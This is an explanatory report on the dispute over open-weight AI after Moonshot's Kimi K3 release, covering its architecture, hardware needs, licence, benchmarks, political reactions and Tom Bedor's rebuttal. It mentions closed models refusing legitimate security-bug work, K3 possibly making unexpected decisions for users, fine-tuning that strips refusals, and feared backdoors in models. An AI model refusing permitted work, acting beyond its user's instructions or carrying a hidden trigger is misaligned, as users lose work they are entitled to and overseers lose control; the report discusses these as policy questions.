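# The dispute over open-source AI after the release of Kimi K3

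## What Kimi K3 is and what an open-weight release hands over

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest AI model that anyone could download and run. It scored close to the best American models, and journalists, business leaders and politicians argued over whether such releases are dangerous. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism". The software developer Tom Bedor took the other side in a blog post titled "The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad".

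### Open weights and open source

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of an enormous number of numerical values, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program for combining them. During training, an algorithm feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The weights store most of what the model has learned, so anyone who has both them and the program has the model.

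American companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. Customers of these closed models send in text and get text back, but never possess the model. K3's two main rivals at its launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Meta helped popularize the practice with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to it with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now publish families of smaller open-weight models but keep their best systems closed.

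"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained to Krywko that people keep confusing the two. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify it, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer has to disclose. K3 partly meets this standard. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report, and Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, counted six engineering repositories under permissive software licences, including the platform of isolated test environments where Moonshot trained the model to act on its own. The licence for the model itself covers weights, configuration files, code and documentation, but not training data. It also puts special terms on one kind of business, which the usual definition of open-source software does not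 allow.

Moonshot seems to know this. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials. Others used "open-source" loosely. The Beijing municipal government used it in the title *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, attributed the term to Moonshot, although the company's announcement uses only "open". Bedor's title uses the term just as loosely. In the July dispute, "open-source AI" almost always meant open-weight models.

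### What the holder of the weights can do

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in the hospital's own format. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and much of the alarm about open weights comes from this possibility.

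Developers of closed models try to prevent harmful use by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is included when someone downloads the model, but fine-tuning can weaken it. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, so anyone who runs the model on other machines doesn't have them unless they build their own.

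Moonshot's test results show the closed models' safeguards at work. The company compared K3 with its rivals on 80 of its own programming tasks, some related to cybersecurity. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused one task and that a less capable model took over from it on 13 more. OpenAI's cybersecurity guard stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on ten.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require the teacher model's weights. Developers routinely do it with their own models. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models, covering three kinds of work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor. On 22 July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said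 that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the charge and experts' doubts about it.

### A model that uses a twenty-seventh of itself

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (some reports say 17 July) and opened it to users of its own services the same day. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. They appeared that day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the date as 26 July, probably because of time zones.

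K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor from a year earlier had 1 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of the other leading open-weight models, has 1.6 trillion. Using all 2.8 trillion at every step would make K3 very slow and expensive to run, so it has a design called a mixture of experts that avoids this.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every layer applies all of its weights to every token. K3 has 93 layers, and in 92 of them most of the weights are divided among blocks called experts. Each of these 92 layers has its own 896 experts and its own router, a small component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the sixteen with the highest scores. The layer then combines their results. Two more experts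 in each layer process every token. Different tokens may take completely different paths through the model. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because engineers don't assign the blocks subjects such as chemistry or French, and any specialization develops during training.

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or under 2%. The share of all parameters active for each token is higher, nearly 4%, because the shared experts and the parts of the model that relate a token to the text before it are always on. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. K3 therefore needs very roughly as much computation per token as a dense model with 104 billion parameters, but it has 27 times as many parameters to store what it has learned.

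K3 also has a context window of about a million tokens, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Kimi K3*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, equates this to about 1,570 printed pages. Long inputs normally take a lot of computation because the standard method compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Moonshot uses this method in only 24 of K3's layers. The other 69 carry forward a running state of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Moonshot says that this design, the sparser experts and better training recipes together give K3 about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", roughly how much ability a model gets from a given amount of computation.

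### Who can run it

A mixture of experts reduces computation, but all 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be loaded in memory. The router may select any expert for the next token, and fetching that expert from disk each time would take far too long.

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in a compressed format of about four bits, or half a byte, per number. These come to 1.4 terabytes. Parts kept at higher precision and the format's bookkeeping data bring the download to about 1.56 terabytes. A good laptop might have a fiftieth of that in working memory. Data centres run such models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved. A common one, NVIDIA's H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eleven of them hold 1,551 gigabytes, slightly less than the 1,561 that K3 takes up, so K3 needs at least twelve just to hold its weights.

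In practice, H200s come in servers of eight, so an operator who needs twelve has to use sixteen. One user ran K3 on two such servers and posted the results on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each accelerator. The remaining memory could hold the model's record of about 309,000 tokens of text, less than a third of the advertised context window. K3 produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request, and 147 a second in total when handling 54 requests at once. That is fast enough for a small team but far too slow for a public service.

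Newer accelerators with about twice the memory make the model easier to run. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the setup guide for that popular serving software, specifies at least eight NVIDIA GB300s, and several such servers for production traffic. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them, because each token has to pass between experts on different chips.

K3 is therefore more "open" to some people than to others. Cloud companies, large firms, governments and the better-equipped universities can run it, as can smaller groups willing to rent two servers by the hour. Hobbyists with a gaming PC cannot, and nearly everybody else will use K3 through a host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. Willison noted that seven hosts offered K3 on the day of its release. By early December, there were eleven.

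This matters for the argument about danger because hosts see their customers' requests and can choose to add filters or close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Users avoid that control only if they run the model on hardware they control themselves. Most individuals can't afford the hardware, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could.

Moonshot gives its weights away in large part because hosts can then run the model on their own computers. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and three days after the launch Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

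### What the licence allows

For most purposes, Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell K3 without paying a fee. Users must keep the copyright notice and obey applicable law, but the licence has no list of forbidden uses of its own and no terms about safeguards.

The restrictions are commercial. A company that sells access to language models as a service, and whose group has had total revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule applies to a company that uses the model only internally or gets it through Moonshot or a certified partner.

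K2's licence was the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with only the display rule added. Moonshot called it "modified MIT", and some reports, including Lv's, wrongly used that name for K3's licence. The newsletter Interconnected called the new hosting rule's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Amazon would have to negotiate with Moonshot to offer K3 to its customers, but a bank can run the model on its own servers without owing Moonshot anything.

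### How good it was at launch

Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". It also warned that K3, which was trained for long and difficult tasks, may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

Independent testing produced the same ranking. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a composite of nine evaluations. That put it third, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (56). The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. Fable 5 had been out for only five weeks, so the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, now looked short.

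The table sets the index beside a few of the results that Moonshot published. The scores are percentages except in the two index rows.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 44 | 50 | 47 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
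| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's 80 tasks) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |

K3 matched the leaders at web research and command-line work but was clearly behind on the hardest scientific questions. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported that it beat both leaders on Arena's popular leaderboard for building web pages. But K3 was more likely than its predecessor to answer wrongly when it did not know the answer. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51%, up from 39% for K2.6.

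The last row of the table needs a correction for safeguards. If Moonshot counted the ten tasks that OpenAI's guard stopped as failures, then GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 52 of the other 70, or 74%, which is slightly better than K3. Some of K3's apparent lead in such comparisons may come from doing tasks that the closed models' guards block.

The second row shows the scores after Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests in September. All three models lost points, and K3 lost the most, which widened its gap with Fable 5 from three points to six. Points on the two scales are not strictly comparable, but the launch scores probably made K3 look somewhat better than it was. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the September index with 53 points each, ahead of all three of July's leaders, and stronger models have been released since. Artificial Analysis now lists K3 as deprecated and directs readers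 to its successor, K3.1 Pro.

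## Who called open models dangerous in July 2026, and who objected

American politicians were worried about Chinese models before K3 came out. By 9 July, some were looking into which American firms used them, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). The release of K3 a week later turned this concern into a public quarrel.

### The launch and the fall in technology shares

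Within hours of K3's launch on 16 July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* described awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Much of this first reaction was based on K3's win on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

Technology shares fell the same day and again on Friday. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the first day's losses at 4.4% for Google, 3.1% for SpaceX, which also develops AI models, and more than 2% for the chipmaker Nvidia. Investors may have reasoned that if a downloadable model is nearly as good as theirs, American labs will have to charge less and will buy fewer chips. But running K3 also takes a lot of chips. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi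 K3* that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, which increases the demand for computing.

K3 may not have caused the whole fall. IBM's shares had dropped 25% that week after disappointing results, and no one can tell from share prices alone how much each piece of bad news contributed. The losses were also mild compared with January 2025, when Nvidia fell 17% in a day after DeepSeek's R1 caught investors' attention.

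On Saturday Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fedasiuk wrote that the American lead, previously six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six. K3's preliminary score on another composite index exactly matched the trend of earlier Chinese models. Its weaker results on September's harder tests favour Mowshowitz's estimate.

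Few of the people arguing had used K3 much. Moonshot paused new subscriptions on Sunday 19 July, when the release of the model's weights was still eight days away.

### The quarrel over Dean Ball's post

Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI before he joined OpenAI. On 17 July he posted six observations about K3 on X. He praised the model but warned that open-weight models discourage investment and are "effectively ungovernable". He also guessed that the administration would use vaguely worded warnings to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models.

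That guess caused much of the dispute. Ball had called such warnings the administration's "best strategy", and many readers thought he was recommending them for his employer's benefit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI and cryptocurrency adviser, replied over the weekend that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Ball answered that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation. He said he supported openness until models became too dangerous, and that K3 had not reached that point.

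After Ball listed government departments that block their employees from using Chinese AI, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War, called him the industry's "supreme village idiot". Michael said that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models and had allowed waivers.

Two professors at Carnegie Mellon University also objected. Russ Salakhutdinov joked that "full AI communism" felt safer than the older story that open weights were like nuclear weapons. Aran Nayebi argued that a science of intelligence needs models that anyone can examine. Stella Biderman, who heads the open-model non-profit EleutherAI, objected as well. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought the alarm was out of proportion.

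Sacks's charge has some support. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies wanted the government to act against Chinese competitors by regulating distillation. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitor.

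But a rule against distillation would still let Moonshot publish any weights it had trained without copying. Ball's post is also weak evidence. On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the administration were again considering restrictions on Chinese models. Mowshowitz insisted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not behind the idea, but he conceded that Ball's prediction was also a "subtle hint" about how to discourage the use of Chinese models. The evidence shows that the labs wanted help against Chinese rivals, but not that they wanted open models eliminated.

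Sacks soon criticized Anthropic. In an *All-In* podcast episode covered in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that treating Chinese models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He said two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on an earlier Kimi model.

Sacks was inconsistent too. He had praised K3 for fixing 15 security bugs that OpenAI's coding tool Codex and Claude Fable had refused to work on. The security expert Alex Stamos replied that closed models refuse so much because of a panic in the Trump administration, which Sacks had defended.

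### Columnists, an accusation and Bedor's post

On Monday 20 July, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story headlined "Top American AI Execs Sound Alarm on Chinese Models" (listed in Hoover Institution, 2026).

The *Washington Examiner* went further in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*, an article whose full title calls Chinese open-source AI "a Trojan horse". It opens by comparing a US government testing centre's April estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models with K3's first place in six of seven Arena categories less than three months later. The comparison is shaky because Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a model can rise in its rankings without making up eight months in general ability.

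Another much-shared column, "When China's open-source AI is a trap", is not about K3. The columnist wrote it before 17 July, when the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due to speak at an AI conference in Shanghai. The column, reposted as *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, warns Europeans and others against adopting Chinese models as a way to avoid depending on America. It argues that openness is a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, and that Communist Party leaders will abandon it "in an instant" if it threatens their power. Foreign users would then lose access to future models, but they could keep running the weights they had already downloaded.

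Xi, by contrast, said in a speech that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" (quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026).

Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation on Wednesday 22 July, alleging large-scale copying, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had broken American export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that by the next day researchers were pointing out that Kratsios lacked evidence for the copying. Neither accusation depends on K3 being open, since Moonshot could have done either and kept the weights private.

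Bedor published *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (2026) on 23 July. He complained of "a loud cohort of journalists, business leaders, and politicians" who call open-source AI a dangerous threat, but he names only a few people:

- Among business leaders he names Ball, and also Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, entrepreneur and podcaster who accuses China of giving AI away to drive out competitors, as he says it did with solar panels and steel.
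- His journalist is Derek Thompson. The passages that Bedor quotes from him are about whether the leading labs can keep their customers, and contain no warning of danger.
- He names no politicians.

The post presents Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as a supporter of open models whose company has good reasons to want them.

Moonshot released K3's weights on Monday 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, noted that Alibaba's cloud division and a platform using Huawei chips could already run the model, which was unlikely to reassure anyone in Washington who was relying on export controls. The same week, according to genaiassembling, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed an open letter supporting open models and opposing premature restrictions. Another column, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’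 AI* (2026), predicted that a crackdown would backfire.

### Afraid of China or afraid of openness

On 4 August, Shao and Graylin (2026) asked in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* whether the race was now between open and closed models. American politicians still saw it mostly as a contest with China.

On 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton (2026), an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that he was concerned about American companies "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models". He warned that the models might contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and that audits offer only limited assurance. He wanted to keep the models away from government agencies and contractors. But in the same letter, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*,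 he urged the administration to nurture an open AI ecosystem in America.

Other politicians took the same position. *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (International Business Times, 23 July 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted to act against Chinese models because, they said, developers had built them with stolen American technology. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report whose foreword, signed by committee chairmen, likens Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers later had to remove. The report finds that the United States lacks its own competitive open-weight model, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

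The people who thought open models were dangerous in themselves were mostly writers and AI companies. Mowshowitz titled part of his post "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He gave about a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, child pornography, harassment and terrorism among the possible uses of open models, but also argues that only an open model can truly belong to its user. OpenAI and Anthropic have long said that their own models are too powerful to release openly, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家 (2026).

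The right policy depends on which of these two fears is the concern. An American open-weight model would help if the danger is a Chinese backdoor, but it would be just as bad as a Chinese one if the danger is that criminals can use any capable model they can download. Mowshowitz, who worried about openness more than almost anyone else in the dispute, opposed a ban on Chinese models and said that Ball did too.

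### What the speakers stood to gain

Dellinger suspected that Ball was really worried about OpenAI's profits, and thought Sacks deserved just as much suspicion. Sacks reportedly has nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and has worked to block regulation of the industry. Others in the dispute also have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from closed models, and Big Technology reported that Anthropic was talking to investors about a possible stock-market listing. Moonshot was planning a listing in Hong Kong. Mozilla, Krikorian's employer, makes open-source software. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Microsoft has interests on both sides, since it rents out computers for running open models and is a major investor in OpenAI.

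The individuals had smaller stakes. Academics such as Nayebi need weights for their research, and software developers such as Bedor benefit from cheap models. Galloway, Thompson and Mowshowitz all need an audience. Cotton's Senate seat was up for election in November. The news coverage by Feng, Chow and Shen also came from an interested party, the *South China Morning Post*, whose owner, Alibaba, develops open-weight models.

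Interests like these are a good reason to check a claim and ask what the speaker has left out, but they don't make the claim false. Both sides have them, so rejecting claims on that basis would discredit both. The claims can be tested directly. For example, anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can check whether fine-tuning removes its refusals.

Statements people make against their own interest are more informative. Ball wrote on 17 July that distillation could not explain K3's performance, although the opposite claim would have suited his employer. Kratsios made a version of that opposite claim five days later. Ball was also cautious about openness before he took his job. In a passage from more than two years earlier, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to open-source, and that this would be "a sad day".

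### Four claims about danger

The warnings of July 2026 come down to four claims, each a chain of cause and effect that evidence can support or break:

1. **Misuse:** once a capable model's weights are public, criminals or hostile states can strip out its refusals and use it for hacking or weapons, and the developer can neither watch them nor take the model back.
2. **Hidden influence:** a Chinese developer trains a backdoor or a political slant into a model, users fail to notice it, and American companies and agencies come to rely on the model anyway.
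3. **Lost investment:** free models drive down what closed labs can charge, investors stop paying for expensive research, and either progress slows or China takes over the market.
4. **Loss of government control:** copies of the weights spread to so many computers and countries that no government can enforce rules on their use, even when models become dangerous enough to need them.

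## Tom Bedor's rebuttal and the replies to it

Tom Bedor's background is in software engineering. In 2024 he was managing machine-learning engineers in San Francisco at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, and he had contributed code to MemGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents.

*The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* has two parts. In the first, Bedor tries to correct how people frame the question. He argues that commercial software depends on open-source software, that governments find open-source software extremely hard to suppress (his example is encryption in the 1990s), that companies outside China also have reasons to develop open models, and that the "AI race" has no clear goal. In the second, he replies to three fears about Chinese models: dumping, propaganda and backdoors. He concludes that open-source AI is coming whatever politicians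 and business leaders want.

Bedor also thinks the frontier labs are happy to open Pandora's box as long as they get to be the "toll collectors", but none of his arguments depends on this view of their motives. Of the four claims about danger, he barely addresses the one about misuse, as his readers noticed.

### Models as a shared layer

Ball had written that AI might become a "public good" if open-weight models came to dominate. Bedor replies that the software industry has long worked much this way, since every program runs on top of other programs. To build Uber, he writes, a company needs programming frameworks, software that sends and receives web traffic, tools for analysing data and many other components. Nobody picks Uber over a rival because of its web server, so Uber gains little from writing its own and keeping it secret. It does better to share that work with other companies,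 even competitors, and compete on the parts customers notice. Bedor adds that closed AI models rely on the same free software as other programs.

He says that whether models will end up in the shared part of the stack "remains to be seen", and that the labs would very much like them not to. His argument is a good answer to the word "communism", because it describes profitable companies giving software away for selfish reasons. But it leaves open whether a large AI model is the kind of software they would give away.

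Another blogger made a similar reply to Ball in *Open-source communism*, arguing that Ball was applying economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved differently from traditional markets. But the reason for that difference may not apply to AI models. In the 1980s Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, wrote GCC, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Fortune (2026) credits its success to the thousands of people who then contributed to it. They mostly gave their own time. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that training a model takes costly hardware and energy as well as labour, in a proportion that traditional open-source projects never faced, and asks where the money will come from.

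The timing of the cost matters as well as its size. Thousands of people have worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet, for 35 years. Their labour would have cost a fortune if anyone had needed to pay for it all at once, but nobody did. A programmer with an old laptop can fix one fault in Linux and share the fix with every user. A training run near the frontier can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone has to commit the money before anyone has a usable model.

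Improvements to a model are also harder to pool. If two banks fine-tune K3 for their own purposes, they end up with two models, and there is no reliable method for combining the strengths of both in one. Models also age quickly, so somebody would have to keep paying for this layer. Code in the Linux kernel can stay useful for decades, whereas K3 had a successor within five months.

On the other hand, only one company needs to pay for a model. Copying finished weights costs almost nothing, so that company can supply everyone else, as Moonshot did in July. Some of the most successful shared software also started inside one company. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (Kelkar, 2026) recounts how two programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs wrote the operating system Unix. AT&T didn't know what to do with it and licensed it to universities for between $150 and $800, and the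 universities began to modify it. AT&T could afford to be generous because Unix had cost it little, but a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs a better reason to share it.

Artzi adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". The shared layer would then depend on closed labs continuing to fund frontier development.

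One of Bedor's opponents argues that the leading labs are also best placed to win the market for models just below the frontier, because a cheaper model is much like the frontier model of some months ago, and the labs have spent those months learning to run it at lower cost. Bedor replies that the labs' huge capital matters less for small models, and that they would rather steer customers to expensive ones. His second point is doubtful, since OpenAI and Google already give away small models.

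Bedor attributes the opposing passage to the journalist Derek Thompson, but the footnote links to Stratechery, a newsletter by Ben Thompson. Bedor probably confused the two writers.

### Companies with a reason to pay

Bedor answers the question of money by naming four kinds of business that have an incentive to develop open models. He says the debate assumes that only the Chinese government has one.

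Chip makers are his best example. Nvidia gains whichever model runs on its chips, so it can treat an open model as advertising for its hardware. It already publishes its own family of open models, Nemotron. Computer makers did something similar in the mainframe era. Kelkar notes that they often sent customers source code with the machine. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if many companies train and run models, none of them may be strong enough to design its own chips. Bedor concedes in a footnote that Nvidia also does well out of the "ocean of capital" now going into frontier training, but he thinks it would benefit either way.

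His second group is American startups. Thinking Machines Lab had recently released an open model, and Bedor says the company and others are betting that models will become cheap and interchangeable, so the profit will come from customising them and selling services around them. If Sacks was right that Thinking Machines had built on an earlier Kimi model, this American example relied partly on Chinese work.

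An earlier post by Bedor, *Coding agents have no moat*, also gives a reason to doubt the bet. In it, he described moving most of his work from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex after running into usage limits. He lost little more than conveniences such as starting a coding session from his phone. He argued that such features give a company no lasting protection because rivals and open-source projects can quickly copy them. If that is true of services around models in general, they are a poor way to earn back the cost of training a model. Fine-tuning a model on a customer's private data may be harder to copy than a code editor, and the startups are presumably counting on that.

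The third group is business customers. Bedor admits that they do little open-source AI development now, but expects them to do more because they will want cheaper models for simple tasks and closer control over their own products. They surely want both, but any bank that wants a cheap model can download K3 for free, so each bank has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the next model.

The case for the last group, large platforms, is the most speculative. Google and Meta depend on advertising revenue, and OpenAI has begun to sell ads. Bedor thinks that if those ads succeed, Google and Meta could release ad-free open models to undercut OpenAI. But even with free weights, every chatbot answer takes computing time, and whoever runs the model has to recover that cost somehow, quite possibly with ads.

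The day after Bedor's post, a group of companies led by Microsoft issued an open letter in favour of open weights, which is evidence that such companies care. The signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include all four of his groups: chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, startups such as Hugging Face and Perplexity, business customers such as Siemens and DoorDash, and the platforms Google, Meta and Amazon. Uber and Block also signed. An early report gave 25 signatories for what is almost certainly the same letter, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August.

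OpenAI also signed, though late. Its signature doesn't fit Bedor's description of frontier labs as united against open models. Neither Anthropic nor Thinking Machines is on the list of signatories.

The signatories want open models but promise no money for them. They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and tools, so the public would pay part of the cost. Artzi suspects that some companies sign such documents on the advice of their public relations departments. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States still had no competitive open-weight model of its own. Four months is a short time to train one, but most of the incentives Bedor lists existed well before July.

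Artzi thinks the Chinese state, which Bedor leaves off his list of payers, is the one most likely to decide the matter. He says this cautiously, because outsiders can't tell how independent the Chinese labs are or how much they receive in subsidies. Bedor is right that plenty of companies outside China want open models, but his case that they will pay for ones as large and capable as K3 is weaker.

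They may not need to. Microsoft and the other signatories want to keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised models for everything else. Cursor, which Sacks said had also built on an earlier Kimi model, seems to have already started doing this. Models some months behind the best could well become a shared layer of the kind Bedor describes, while the newest ones stay closed and expensive. Several groups on his list could afford to maintain such a layer.

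The benefits of such a layer might go mainly to companies. In Kelkar's history, free software set out to give computer users control over their machines but ended up giving freedom to developers instead. K3 seems to follow the same pattern, since a cloud company can run it and a hobbyist can't. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) had already warned that open-weight models would not democratise AI in the way their advocates promised.

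### A race without a finish line

Much of the alarm over K3 concerned America "losing the AI race". Bedor asks whether the goal of this race is to build the best model, to sell the most tokens, or "to destroy humanity first". He thinks an "AI race" makes no more sense than an "Internet race". The race to the moon ended when someone landed there, but a new general technology has no such endpoint. If countries are competing at all, he says, they are competing to absorb the technology and grow their economies, and free models help them do that.

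Microsoft and its co-signatories make the same argument in more patriotic terms. They write that America wins by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that no single frontier model will determine the outcome.

Bedor is plainly right about that kind of competition, if the models are safe to use. A hospital in Ohio that gets a good model for free is better off, whoever trained it. His opponents believe there is also another competition, one with a finish line.

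Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, described it for him. A few people expect a "singularity", a point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. In a more modest version, which doesn't require superintelligence, an AI far better than any defender at finding weaknesses in computer systems could serve as a weapon, and a government would care a great deal about who had it first.

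The argument for a decisive lead depends on self-improvement. If progress is steady, a six-month lead amounts to six months of ordinary progress. But if AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, the lab with the best system speeds up first. Its six-month lead may then amount to several years of progress at the earlier rate, and a follower that used to catch up on schedule falls further behind. The internet never gave any country a runaway lead like this. By comparing AI to the internet, Bedor assumes that AI won't either, which is what his opponents dispute. Artzi is sceptical of the frontier labs' valuations, but he makes an exception if they reach recursive self-improvement "real soon".

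One commenter replied that no lab has ever had much of a research lead, so a second lab would reach any such threshold within weeks or months of the first. That may be so, but someone could do a lot of damage in weeks with a weapon that nobody has a defence against. K3 was close to the models on sale in July, but that doesn't show how far it was from any models the American labs had not released.

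Even if there is a race, *open* Chinese models aren't necessarily the threat. Any American lab can study K3's weights and technical report for free. A company racing to build a decisive weapon would have kept both secret. People who believe in the race should probably worry more if the best Chinese labs stop publishing.

They can still object to openness for indirect reasons, such as its effect on export controls or on the income that pays for American research. Both objections are serious, but Bedor could accept them without believing that a country wins by finishing first.

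### The argument on Hacker News

Bedor's post started a long thread on Hacker News, and he joined in. Many commenters agreed with him. The critics had two main complaints.

The first was about his title. One commenter compared open-source software to the source code of Photoshop released under an open licence, an open-weight model to the Photoshop program without its source code, and a closed model to a version that runs only on Adobe's website. By this analogy, Moonshot had given away a program that people can run but can't really read. The commenter recommended OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a genuinely open-source model.

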